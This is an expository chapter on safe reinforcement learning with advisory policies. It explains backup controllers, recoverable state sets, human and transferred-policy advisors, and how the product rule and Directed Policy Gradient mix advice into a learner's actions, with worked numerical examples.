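# Advisory policies for learning agents: backup controllers, safe experts and other agents as safeguards

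## Advisory policies and the learners they guide

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more. Outside a simulator, some errors break the machine the agent controls or hurt people nearby. One remedy is an advisory policy, a second rule for choosing actions that is separate from the one being trained. It influences or replaces the agent's choice before the machine carries it out. The advisor may be a simple emergency controller, an older controller that does the job safely but slowly, or another trained agent.

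Anyone who builds a learning agent with an advisory policy needs to know how advice changes what the agent learns and how a simple controller can keep a complicated one safe. Machine-learning researchers mostly studied the first question, while control engineers studied the second.

### A robot on a table

A small simulated task from *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) can introduce the vocabulary. A robot stands near one corner of a square table with sides one unit long, and must dock at a charging station in the middle. At each step it can go forward 0.005 units, or turn left or right by 0.1 radians (a little under six degrees). The robot earns 100 points for docking and loses 50 for falling off the table. An attempt, or episode, ends when the robot docks or falls, or after 2,000 steps.

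The state is the robot's situation at a given step, here its position and heading. The actions are the three moves. The reward is the number the robot receives after each step, and on this table it is almost always zero. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. These rewards are usually discounted, which means each is multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, docking a hundred steps from now adds about 37 to the return instead of 100.

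A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. At one spot on the table, for example, it might assign a probability of 80 per cent to forward, 15 to left and 5 to right. The learner is the agent whose policy is being trained. Control engineers, who often aren't dealing with learning, call the same component the nominal, advanced or primary controller.

The task is hard because even a direct route to the charger takes over a hundred steps, and the robot gets no signal along the way that it is getting closer. An untrained robot that moves at random may well reach the edge before it reaches the charger.

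### Two ways of learning, and what "on-policy" means

Q-learning keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the return that would follow from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. After each step the learner corrects the estimate a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, α is 0.1, and the robot drives off the edge. The episode is over, so nothing follows the −50, and the estimate for going forward from that spot drops from 0 to −5. To act, the robot mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and now and then a random one so that it keeps discovering things. (On a real table the positions are too many to list, and a neural network stands in for the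 list of estimates.)

Policy-gradient learning does without the estimates and adjusts the policy itself. The policy is typically a neural network whose outputs are the probabilities of the actions. The learner runs some episodes, works out the return that followed each action, and changes the network's weights so as to reduce the loss

L = − Σ Rₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

in which Rₜ is the return from step t onwards and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken. Actions with high returns behind them become more likely. The learner then throws the episodes away and collects new ones, because the old ones came from a policy that no longer exists.

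An on-policy method learns about the policy that is choosing the actions. Policy gradient is strictly on-policy, because its update is correct only if each action appears in the data as often as the policy's probabilities imply. If the policy gives an action a 1 per cent chance and an advisor forces that action at every visit, the update gives it a hundred times too much weight. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018) report in a footnote to *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, without figures, that even a more robust modern variant of policy gradient diverged when forced actions overrode it only slightly. Q-learning is off-policy. Its update uses the best next action, whatever the robot did next, so it can learn from experience that an advisor produced.

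Q-learning is not always the better learner under advice, though, as a two-state example in the 2018 paper shows. In the first state, the learner can take 1 point or move to the second state for no points. In the second state, one action earns 10 points and the other loses 10, and a faulty advisor always forces the losing action. Q-learning still values moving on at 10, because its update uses the best action in the second state rather than the one the advisor will impose, so it repeatedly moves on and loses 10 points. A policy-gradient learner whose update properly accounts for the advice gets a return of −10 for moving on, and learns to take the 1 point instead. SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, also learns to take the 1 point, because its update uses the action actually taken next.

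The example assumes that the Q-learner found the 10 points before the faulty advice began. If the advisor had been there from the first day, with every estimate starting at zero, the learner would never have tried the good action. It would have rated moving on at 0 and taken the 1 point. Still, Q-learning estimates what the learner could earn if it were free to choose, while a policy-gradient learner adapts to having the advisor in place.

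### Why advice has to come first

If the robot is one step from the table's edge and facing it, rewards alone cannot prevent the next step. A designer can give a reward of −50 for the fall or subtract a few points as the robot gets close, but either penalty affects only later choices, because rewards change behaviour only through the learning rule. In one of the 2019 experiments on this table, the policy-gradient learner updated its weights once every sixteen episodes, so a robot learning at that pace could fall sixteen times before the first penalty changed its behaviour.

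Plisnier and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 against most methods of learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a 2020 survey by Najar and Chetouani, distinguishes guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. Like much of the literature, the survey counts both as advice, but only guidance can prevent harm.

The robot can still drive off an edge after it has learned that edges are bad. If it picks among three actions at random on average one step in a hundred, it will drive forward at the edge about once in every 300 steps it spends there. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, rejected the usual exploration methods because their random component always leaves some chance of a disastrous move.

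A learner can rely on feedback where mistakes do little harm, as in a simulator. Other methods change the learner's goal, for example by penalising variable returns, or use a measure of risk to steer exploration. But a learner that must discover for itself which actions are risky is least careful early in training, when it knows least. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise methods that estimate risk during training for this reason, and note that protection is desirable from the earliest steps.

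Advice can rule out harm only if it is hard and arrives in time. Soft advice makes actions more or less likely but forbids none, so the learner may still take a dangerous action. Hard advice either leaves the learner no choice or gives the forbidden actions probability zero. The table robot can turn on the spot, so its advisor may wait until the last step, but a car's advisor cannot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no rule yet but can no longer brake in time. The advisor has to step in while the state is still recoverable, meaning that its own policy can reach a permanently safe region from there without harm on the way. The component that decides at each step whether the advisor must step in is the monitor, and a step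 at which the advisor's action replaces the learner's is an override.

### Three sources of advice

A backup policy has one task: to bring the system to safety and keep it there, regardless of the reward. For the robot on the table, it is a one-line rule: when the robot is close to an edge and facing it, turn until it no longer faces the edge. This rule can be trusted to keep the robot on the table but not to find the charger, and it covers only the hazards the designer thought of, which do not include a cat on the table. When hazards move, a one-line rule is hard to write, and the backup policy may itself have to be learned. Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, trained one to make evasive movements from arbitrary starting states of a robot. While the robot learns other tasks, the backup policy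 is used to estimate the risk of a collision and to provide an alternative action when the estimate is too high. A learned backup policy should be trusted only as far as its training and testing justify, and they provide weaker assurance than a proof.

A safe expert does the whole task without harm, but not as well as possible. Many plants already have one, the controller that has run them for years. *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (Rosenstein and Barto, 2002) shows how far such a controller can fall short. In its simulation of a ship, a hand-made controller always steers straight at the goal and ignores the current. It arrives every time, but takes 1,111 seconds, when the best possible route takes 536.6. A learner that always follows this controller will keep taking about twice as long as necessary. The simulated sea has no rocks, so the example shows that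 the controller is dependable and slow, but provides little evidence about safety.

An advisory policy's label depends more on its role than on its program. For a simulated gas turbine, Hans and colleagues used a backup policy that adds fuel up to a level of 0.4 and cuts it above that level. This rule represents an existing controller that is safe but sub-optimal.

Another agent is the least certain safeguard of the three. It may have learned the same task or a similar one, and its advice is based on what worked there. Plisnier and colleagues tested this with an agent that had learned to navigate one simulated house and then advised a beginner in a second house, where two of the doors had moved. Much of what the first agent knew was still right, but some of it led into walls. Such advice can save a learner a lot of time, but it isn't designed to prevent harm, and a high score in the first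 house is no evidence that the advice is safe in the second.

People can fill any of these roles. García and Fernández observe that a teacher may be a human or a simple controller and need not be an expert in the task, but that constant human monitoring may be too expensive in practice. When the learner has to ask for advice and each answer counts against it, the advisor is usually called a mentor.

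In 2018 Plisnier and colleagues listed backup policies, safe but sub-optimal experts and other agents as sources that could all feed the same algorithm. This is mathematically correct, because each source supplies a probability for every action in the current state, and the learner's update doesn't depend on where those probabilities came from. For an assessor, however, the source is the main concern, because the same formula that lets a proven backup policy forbid a dangerous action would let a confused agent forbid the only safe one.

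### Two lines of work

Najar and Chetouani trace the idea of a machine that takes advice to the "Advice Taker" that John McCarthy described in 1959, a program that could learn by being told. An early example in reinforcement learning is Clouse and Utgoff's *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992). As García and Fernández describe it, a human teacher watched the learner and supplied an action whenever one seemed necessary, and the method treated that action as correct. In Maclin and Shavlik's *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), an observer could write suggestions in a simple programming language at any point in training. The system built these suggestions into a Q-learner's estimates, and later experience could refine them.

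Maclin and Shavlik were interested in advice because it could speed up reinforcement learning, which needed many episodes. The concern with safety came from robotics and industry. Rosenstein and Barto mention an earlier two-legged robot that Benbrahim and Franklin had equipped with pre-trained controllers, called "guardians", which modified the joint commands whenever these violated a constraint. Hans and colleagues, most of them at Siemens, wanted a learner to be able to explore a working plant without damaging it. In 2008 they introduced the backup policy, along with a safety function that estimates how dangerous an action is before the plant carries it out.

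In 2013, Shane Griffith and colleagues proposed policy shaping, which turns a human's feedback into a policy and multiplies it, action by action, with the learner's. Later researchers could combine any two policies this way, although the human's policy still had to be built slowly from feedback on past actions. Two years later, García and Fernández organised the scattered work on safety into methods that change what the learner optimises and methods that change how it explores. They placed teachers' advice and the backup policy of Hans and colleagues in the second group. Plisnier and colleagues added a way in 2018 for policy-gradient learners to follow instructions without disrupting their own training.

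Control engineers had meanwhile developed fallback controllers with little reference to learning. The best-known account of this approach is Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" of 2001, which, in the summary by Crenshaw (2008), describes an architecture that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, keeping the safety of the first and gaining the features of the second. Engineers now often call the wider family of such methods run time assurance, and it has saved lives. In May 2016, as Hobbs and colleagues recount, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the pilot could not hear him. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out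 of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The main controller on that flight was a human, but the safety system did not depend on that fact. Hobbs and colleagues count this independence as a chief merit of the approach, since engineers can replace the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. When the main controller is a learner, however, an override changes the experience it trains on, and a fallback design that treats the learner as a black box does not account for the consequences. Research on advice studies these consequences, but much of it assumes that the advisor is good.

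### The order of the work

A builder who combines the two lines of work has to make the decisions in order, because each one limits the next. The first step is to choose the advisor and check from which states it can keep the system safe, since no later step can make up for a bad advisor. The builder then decides whether the advice will influence the learner's choice or rule out actions, and sets the rule by which the monitor hands over control. It makes sense to train the learner only after these decisions are settled, because they determine what experience it will get. If no safe controller exists for the task, the builder has to arrange for a mentor and decide when the learner should ask for help. These safeguards reduce performance, but the builder can measure the loss and recover part of it. Finally, the builder has to make the case to an independent reviewer that the whole system is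 safe.

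## Choosing an advisor and checking that it is safe

An advisor that takes control of a machine must avoid harm from the moment it takes over and for as long as necessary. No controller can do this from every state, so the builder has to find out which states it can do it from. An advisor that only makes suggestions doesn't need to be as safe, provided that some other policy can override a harmful action.

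### The safe set, the terminal region and the recoverable states

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a review of three ways to use a backup policy, defines the requirement with three sets of states.

The safe set, C, contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall, and its state is its speed and its distance from the wall. Then C contains every state with a distance greater than zero, including some in which a crash is certain.

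The terminal region, S₀, is a part of C that the system never leaves once it is inside and following the backup policy. If the car's backup policy is to brake, S₀ is the set of states in which the car is stopped short of the wall.

These two sets make the earlier definition of a recoverable state exact. If the system starts in state x₀ and x(t) is its state after the backup has run for t seconds, the set of recoverable states is

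R(T) = { x₀ : x(t) is in C for every t from 0 to T, and x(T) is in S₀ }.

Without the condition on x(T), a backup could pass the check by delaying harm until after the predicted period. For example, a ten-second prediction does not rule out harm in the eleventh second unless the system ends in a state where it can safely stay. *SAFTER* (2026), a method for filtering a learner's commands, places the same condition on its backup. Kim and colleagues also require the backup to recover from every state in some neighbourhood of S₀, so that a small disturbance cannot leave the system unable to return to safety.

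A car that travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared takes 2 / 0.5 = 4 seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is 1 metre per second, so it needs 4 metres. In general, the stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b is the deceleration. At 2 metres per second, the recoverable states, where braking can still keep the car off the wall, are therefore those with more than 4 metres of clear road. At half the speed, 1 metre is enough.

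A longer horizon T lets more states pass the test. If the computer predicts only 3 seconds ahead, the car is still rolling at 0.5 metres per second when the prediction ends, so the state fails even on an empty road a kilometre long. But a longer horizon also takes more computation and relies on the model of the car for longer.

If the brakes can deliver at most 0.5 and the car cannot steer, no other advisor could do better than 4 metres. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) generalises this limit. Every system has a largest set of safe states within which some policy can keep it forever. From any state outside that set, no stationary policy (a rule that doesn't change over time) can stay safe forever with probability 1. A real backup usually covers only part of this set, and builders can compare candidates by how much of it they cover.

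### How a weak backup shrinks the set

Suppose the backup brakes at only 0.25 metres per second squared, so the car now needs 8 metres to stop. With 6 metres of road left, the brakes could still stop the car, but this backup would not use them hard enough. The builder therefore has to keep the learner further from the wall than the brakes require. If the builder still assumes that 4 metres is enough, the car will crash.

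Slow reactions have a similar effect. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, worked out the clear distance that a robot needs if it may accelerate at a rate A for up to ε seconds before its next decision:

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

Suppose the car has its full brakes again, A is 0.5 and ε is half a second. In that half second the car covers 1.06 metres and speeds up to 2.25 metres per second. It then needs another 5.06 metres to stop, so the total distance required rises from 4 metres to 6.1. If the obstacle is a pedestrian who may walk towards the car at 1 metre per second, the car must also allow for the 5 metres the pedestrian could cover before the car stops, which brings the total to 11.1 metres.

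Where the backup policy takes the vehicle also matters. In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, a vehicle with the same speed and acceleration limit has to follow a line on one side of a disc in the middle of a plane without hitting the disc, but its backup policy heads for a line on the other side. From many states, an immediate retreat would have failed, even though the vehicle could safely have driven on and turned back later. According to the review, an overly aggressive backup can shrink the recoverable set just as a poor one does.

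These calculations assume that the builder knows how the system moves. If the builder has to learn a model from data, recovery can be established only with some probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that predicts a range of possible next states. A state counts as recoverable if, with high probability, the backup can within a fixed number of steps return the system to a region already certified as safe. In an example with a pole balanced on a moving cart, the predicted ranges have a confidence level of 99.99 per cent. That figure is reliable only to the extent that the statistical model fits the real cart.

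### A hand-designed controller and its proof

A hand-designed controller is usually the first candidate, because an engineer can write down what it does and analyse it. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it starts at rest and accelerates only when the distance required by their formula is clear. The design depends on the robot always being free to brake. If the robot finds no safe new path, it brakes along the old one, which it has already checked.

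The proof uses symbols instead of numbers, so it covers every speed, braking power and delay. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try, and showing a lower failure rate takes more successful trials. But the proof applies only to the model it assumes. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver half of what the engineer entered for b, the car hits the wall even though the theorem is true. An assessor should therefore ask for both the proof and measurements of the worst braking, the longest delay and the fastest obstacle.

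A safe expert that has run a plant for years may have a good record but no proof that it is safe. The record covers only the states the expert reached. A learner may take the plant into states from which the expert never had to recover, and the record is little evidence that it could.

### When it is safe to stop

The simplest backup is to stop or do nothing. This works for the robot on the table described earlier, because the robot stays where it is when its motors are off, and nothing is coming towards it. But a pole balanced upright falls over if the controller does nothing, and an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air.

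Moving obstacles can make stopping unsafe, even for a machine that can easily stand still. Kim and colleagues simulate a robot in a narrow corridor with an obstacle that is as wide as the corridor and moves along it at 3 metres per second. The robot's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, so it cannot outrun the obstacle, and if it stops in the corridor the obstacle will hit it. The robot's terminal region consists of the goal and a pocket in the side wall, and its backup policy has to drive to the pocket and wait there.

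Under a standard called passive safety, a robot is not at fault for a collision if it is standing still when something hits it. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, this allows the robot to stop right in front of a vehicle that can no longer avoid it. They therefore also proved a stricter property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to brake. The proof assumes an upper limit on the other party's reaction time and a lower limit on its braking power, which an engineer can only estimate for strangers on a public road.

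Driverless cars already face this problem. When one cannot continue, it falls back to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually by slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on its hazard lights. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes stopping in a motorway lane as usually unsafe, because the surrounding traffic is much faster, and the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop. Stopping in the lane is less risky on a slower street. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

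*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of stops that went wrong. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In 2024, several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In 2026, a car in Austin reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and got in the way of an emergency medical vehicle. These reports cannot show that driving on would have been safer, since nobody reports the crashes that stopping prevented, but they do show that avoiding collisions is not enough to define the safe set for a vehicle on a public street.

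### An advisor valid only in part of the state space

Engineers often tune a controller for one operating point and trust it only near that point. Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023) studied learners with advisors of this kind, called local guides, in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*. Each guide has a confidence function λ(s) that assigns every state s a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest arrangement, the guide acts whenever λ(s) reaches a chosen threshold, and the learner acts everywhere else.

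They tested this arrangement on three simulated tasks with forbidden zones, using scripted emergency procedures as guides. The learners that followed the procedures stayed out of the forbidden zones throughout training and scored better than unguided learners. On a scale where 1 means earning the best observed return from the start of training to the end, the guided learner scored 0.69 on swinging up a pole on a cart, while the unguided learner scored 0.01. On the other two tasks, the guided learner scored 0.55 against 0.39, and 0.43 against −0.29.

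All these experiments used a confidence function that was known in advance, which Daoudi and colleagues acknowledge may be a strong assumption in more complex systems. The assessor has to check this function as carefully as they check the guide. If λ is too low near a hazard, the learner has to handle it without the guide's help, and if λ is too high, the guide takes over in states it was never built for.

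A local guide must also keep the system inside its region. A guide can make good choices everywhere in that region and still let the system drift out. The region is then not a terminal region, and the guide is not yet a backup policy, so the builder must show that another advisor can take over at the edge.

### A learned backup that starts from hand-designed ones

Hand-designed backups tend to be reliable in small regions, and learning can extend their reach. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) starts with several hand-designed backup policies, each with a small terminal region, and adds a neural network as another backup. The hand-designed policies control the system inside their terminal regions. In a thin band around each region the method blends the two, and beyond the band the network takes over. The network therefore only has to steer the system to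 a place where a proven controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

At each step, a computer uses the equations of motion to predict where every backup would take the system. The state counts as recoverable if at least one backup would keep the system in the safe set and bring it to that backup's terminal region. A bad network may fail to add recoverable states, but it cannot remove those that the hand-designed backups cover. Rabiee and Safari prove that a system which starts in a recoverable state never leaves the safe set, however badly the network performs. The theorem assumes that the equations of motion are correct and that the terminal regions don't overlap.

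It also requires a margin, because the computer checks the predicted path only at separate instants. If the checks are 0.1 seconds apart, every moment is within 0.05 seconds of a check. A car at 2 metres per second can move up to 0.1 metres in that time, so the margin must be at least 0.1 metres.

The network's reward during training is roughly the smallest safety margin along its predicted path, so it learns to recover from more and more states. Rabiee and Safari tried this on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. They used two hand-designed backups, one designed to hold the pendulum upright and the other to hold it horizontal. The task's reward was highest at about 46 degrees from upright, an angle from which neither backup could recover. As the network trained, the set of states it could recover from grew to include that angle. A second network, learning the task, then earned more reward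 than it did with the hand-designed backups alone. It never left the safe set, whereas an unprotected learner left it repeatedly.

A pendulum has only two state variables and well-known equations, so this experiment demonstrates the method but gives little evidence of how it would perform on a warehouse robot. The theorem also does not guarantee that the set of recoverable states grows steadily. An update to the network may remove states that an earlier version could recover from, so the builder has to check the starting states again after each update.

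*RECREG* (2026) describes a backup policy that learns alongside the task policy while the system estimates which states are safe. The task policy may act whenever the current state is in the estimated safe set. This approach is useful where no hand-designed controller exists, but early in training the estimate can be wrong and allow unsafe actions. A backup learned from scratch should do its early training in a simulator unless a monitor can check each recovery path during operation. With such a monitor, the builder does not have to verify the backup in advance.

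### A human expert

When nobody can write a controller, a person with a joystick is the obvious advisor. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined how good such a person's corrections are. Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. They watched two camera views and took over when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. Over the 24 runs, a person was in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next).

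To judge the corrections, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a strong reference policy for each task, together with its estimates Q*(s, a) of the return from each action. The only reward came at the goal, so an action that leads to the goal in n steps has a value proportional to γⁿ, and they could convert values back into numbers of steps. Their measure of suboptimality is

n(s, a) / n(s, a*),

where a is the person's action and a* is the reference policy's action in the same state. A score of 1 is as good as the reference, and a score of 3 means that the goal is now three times as many steps away as it need be.

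The takeovers had an average score of 3.16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations, in which people do the task themselves. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that 30.1 per cent of takeovers, measured from start to finish, left the robot further from the goal than before. Still, the person's action was better than the robot's own in between 51.8 and 69.9 per cent of corrections.

The score of 3.16 has several limitations. It is a ratio, so ten wasted steps worsen the score far more near the goal than at the start. The reference is a learned policy, and it may undervalue a sound approach that it did not converge on, such as grasping an object from the other side. Most importantly, the score measures time, not harm, so someone who rightly moves the arm slowly around a fragile object would score badly.

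The finding about timing is more worrying for safety. People tended to intervene after progress had stalled for a while, and rarely in response to a single bad action. This may be partly because the study's protocol had them watch for a lack of progress. But a supervisor who works this way will miss many dangers, since a car 3.9 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second has not stalled. Before relying on a human advisor, an assessor should want to see trials that record reaction times and damage when danger develops quickly.

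A learner can still learn from takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a method that gives the learner a small bonus for the actions people took, without requiring it to copy them. The bonus does not count towards the value of the states before a takeover, because otherwise the learner would learn to prefer the mistakes that led to its rescue. On a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, this method completed the task in 15 of 30 attempts. A method that combined reinforcement learning with plain imitation of the takeovers never completed it.

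### A policy trained for another task

A builder may already have a policy that does a similar task well. There is little direct evidence on how safe such policies are as advisors, and it gives no reason for confidence. In the experiment by Plisnier and colleagues, the agent that moved to a second house led the learner it advised into walls. Daoudi and colleagues used half-trained agents as guides on the same task they had been training for. When the task was catching a ball in a cup, a learner that strictly obeyed its guide scored 0.74 on their scale, and a learner with no guide scored 0.73. When it was moving a point mass, the obedient learner scored 0.63 and the unguided one 0.72. Safety was not at stake in these two tasks, but a guide from a different task would have the same weaknesses and some new ones.

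A transferred policy is also likely to be weakest close to a catastrophe, where a backup policy matters most. As Daoudi and colleagues observe, data from such situations are almost impossible to collect, because entering them is too dangerous. A policy trained to carry boxes quickly through an empty warehouse, for example, would not have learned to slow down for people.

The builder should recalculate the policy's recoverable states using the new task's safe set and terminal region. Rabiee and Safari's design offers a cautious way to use the policy. Their theorem doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so a network from another task could replace theirs among the hand-designed backups. If its advice is useless, the system keeps the recoverable states it had before.

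### What to ask of each advisor

| Advisor | Required evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed controller | A proof or calculation of its recoverable states, with measured limits for braking, delay and obstacle speed | The real machine is weaker or slower than the model |
| Stopping or doing nothing | An analysis showing that the system stays safe at rest, including what others nearby will do | It stops in a dangerous place or blocks the way |
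| Controller valid in one region | A tested map of the region, and a safe handover at its edge | It acts outside its region, or lets the system drift out |
| Learned backup | Predicted paths that end in the terminal region of a proven controller, and a validated model | Errors in the model make unrecoverable states look recoverable |
| Human expert | Trials with fast-developing dangers, recording reaction times and harm | The person steps in too late, or makes matters worse |
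| Policy trained for another task | A new calculation of its recoverable states for the present task | It does what worked in the old task |

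## Mixing advice into the learner's choice of action

One way to use an advisor is to combine its action probabilities with the learner's at every step. The advisor must be able to give a probability for every action. The same formula handles both mild preferences and absolute prohibitions.

### The product rule

The formula comes from the policy shaping that Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013. Write π_L for the learner's policy and π_A for the advisor's. The robot draws its action from

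π(a | s) = π_L(a | s) π_A(a | s) / Σ_b π_L(b | s) π_A(b | s).

The numerator multiplies the two probabilities for action a. The denominator sums over all actions b so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose the learner on the table gives forward, left and right the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the advisor gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.07, 0.02 and 0.08, and dividing these by their sum, 0.17, gives about 0.41, 0.12 and 0.47. The learner preferred forward to right by seven to one and the advisor preferred right to forward by eight to one, so right is more likely than forward in the mixture by eight to seven.

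Later in training, the learner may strongly favor forward, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. The same advice now changes these to about 0.96, 0.005 and 0.04. The advisor's eight-to-one preference for right is too weak to overcome the learner's 198-to-one preference for forward.

An advisor with no advice to give assigns the same positive number to every action, and the mixture then equals the learner's policy. A builder can therefore turn the advice off by setting every number to one.

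Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2023) renamed the rule Policy Intersection in *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning*, because an action needs support from both policies. They also mention a Policy Union, which adds the probabilities, but did not test it. The difference matters a lot for safety. If the advisor gives forward a probability of zero and the learner gives it 0.7, averaging the two policies still leaves it at 0.35, whereas multiplying them brings it to zero.

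### Soft advice and hard advice

Soft advice gives every action a nonzero probability, so a confident learner can always override it. Plisnier and colleagues recommend it when advice comes from a source that may be wrong, such as a rule of thumb, a human teacher or an agent trained on another task. Soft advice is a poor defence against a harmful action, because small chances add up over many steps. An action with a 0.1 per cent chance at each step has a 63 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 steps.

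Hard advice gives at least one action a probability of 0. If the advisor gives forward 0 and each turn 0.5, a learner that had given forward a probability of 0.99 will turn left or right with equal probability. The strictest advice gives one action a probability of 1 and all the others 0, which leaves the learner no choice. Plisnier and colleagues reserve this deterministic advice for mandatory rules that someone has proven safe.

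If the advisor vetoes some actions and the learner's probability for every permitted action has rounded down to zero, the formula divides zero by zero. In the 2023 paper, either policy can choose the action in this case, depending on the problem. When the advisor is a backup policy, the advisor must choose. The paper's method for continuous actions instead carries out the learner's action when the two policies cannot be reconciled, which may suit an energy-saving task but is the wrong default for a safeguard.

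A graded warning falls between a preference and a veto. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the advisor's policy with P(safe | s, a), the probability, according to a safety model, that action a is safe in state s. Suppose the model rates driving forward at 0.1 and each of two turns at 0.9. A robot that chooses forward with probability 0.7 and the turns with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 has a 34 per cent chance of acting safely. Multiplying these probabilities by the ratings and normalising changes them to about 0.21, 0.53 and 0.26, which raises the chance of a safe action to 74 per cent. The paper proves that the procedure never makes a policy less safe in any state, as judged by the same model. But the robot still drives forward about one time in five, because the rating for that action is above zero.

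Such a shield normally judges only the next action. A designer can write later steps into the model, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) warns that specifying them exactly may be cumbersome. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) describes a version that looks further ahead by weighting each action by the probability that the system will stay safe for a fixed number of steps under the backup policy. This nearly tests whether the next state is recoverable, but it doesn't account for what happens after the last of those steps.

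### Why replaced actions upset policy gradient

The product rule changes which actions the robot takes, and a policy-gradient learner is sensitive to that. Its network computes a score z for every action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π_L(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

After an action a with return R, the plain update changes the score of a in proportion to R(1 − π_L(a)) and the score of every other action b in proportion to −R π_L(b).

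Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.01 to an action that leads to a return of −10. Acting alone, it tries the action on one visit in a hundred. Each try lowers the action's score by an amount proportional to 9.9, and these corrections become rarer as the action does. If an advisor forces the action at every visit, every visit lowers the score. The corrections also don't shrink as the probability falls, because 1 − π_L(a) approaches 1. The score keeps dropping without limit, and since one set of weights produces the scores for all states, the damage can spread to states where the advisor never intervened.

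When a forced action has a positive return, the plain update can instead gradually make the learner imitate the advisor, even if the advisor's choice is no better than its own. For example, if every action in a state leads to a return of 10, the update still raises the score of the forced action and lowers the others.

### Differentiating the mixed policy

Plisnier and colleagues repaired this in 2018 with a method they called Directed Policy Gradient, and generalised it a year later as the Actor-Advisor. In both, the advice is a second input to the policy network. The network computes the learner's probabilities from the state, multiplies them by the advice and normalises the result as its last operation. The robot draws its action from that output, and the loss uses the same output:

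L = − Σ Rₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, π_A).

Each action now comes from exactly the distribution that the update assumes, so the learning is on-policy again, whoever wrote the advice. The advice has no weights of its own to train. For one step, the logarithm splits into three parts:

log π(a) = log π_L(a) + log π_A(a) − log Σ_b π_L(b) π_A(b).

If the advice gives every action the same number P, the last part becomes −log P because the learner's probabilities add up to 1. This cancels the middle part, leaving the ordinary policy gradient loss.

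If the advice is deterministic, the middle part is log 1, which is zero, and only the chosen action's term remains in the sum. The loss is then log π_L(a) − log π_L(a), which is zero whatever the weights are. Its gradient is therefore zero too, and the learner learns nothing from its choice at that step.

For all other advice, Plisnier and colleagues relied on experiments. A learner with softmax outputs has a simple answer, however, because multiplying by the advice is the same as adding its logarithm to the score:

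π(a) = exp(z_a + log π_A(a)) / Σ_b exp(z_b + log π_A(b)).

The learner trains as usual, with a fixed offset added to each action's score. In the example with three actions, the advice adds −2.30 to forward and −0.22 to right, a gap of 2.08. The learner cancels this advice once it has raised forward's score by 2.08 relative to right's. A forbidden action gets an offset of minus infinity, which no finite score can cancel.

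Soft advice therefore changes which actions the learner tries, but it does not change which policy would earn the most. A learner that explores enough can still reach that policy. (The 2018 network passed each score through a different function, the sigmoid, before multiplying, so its offset applies to the logarithm of that output.)

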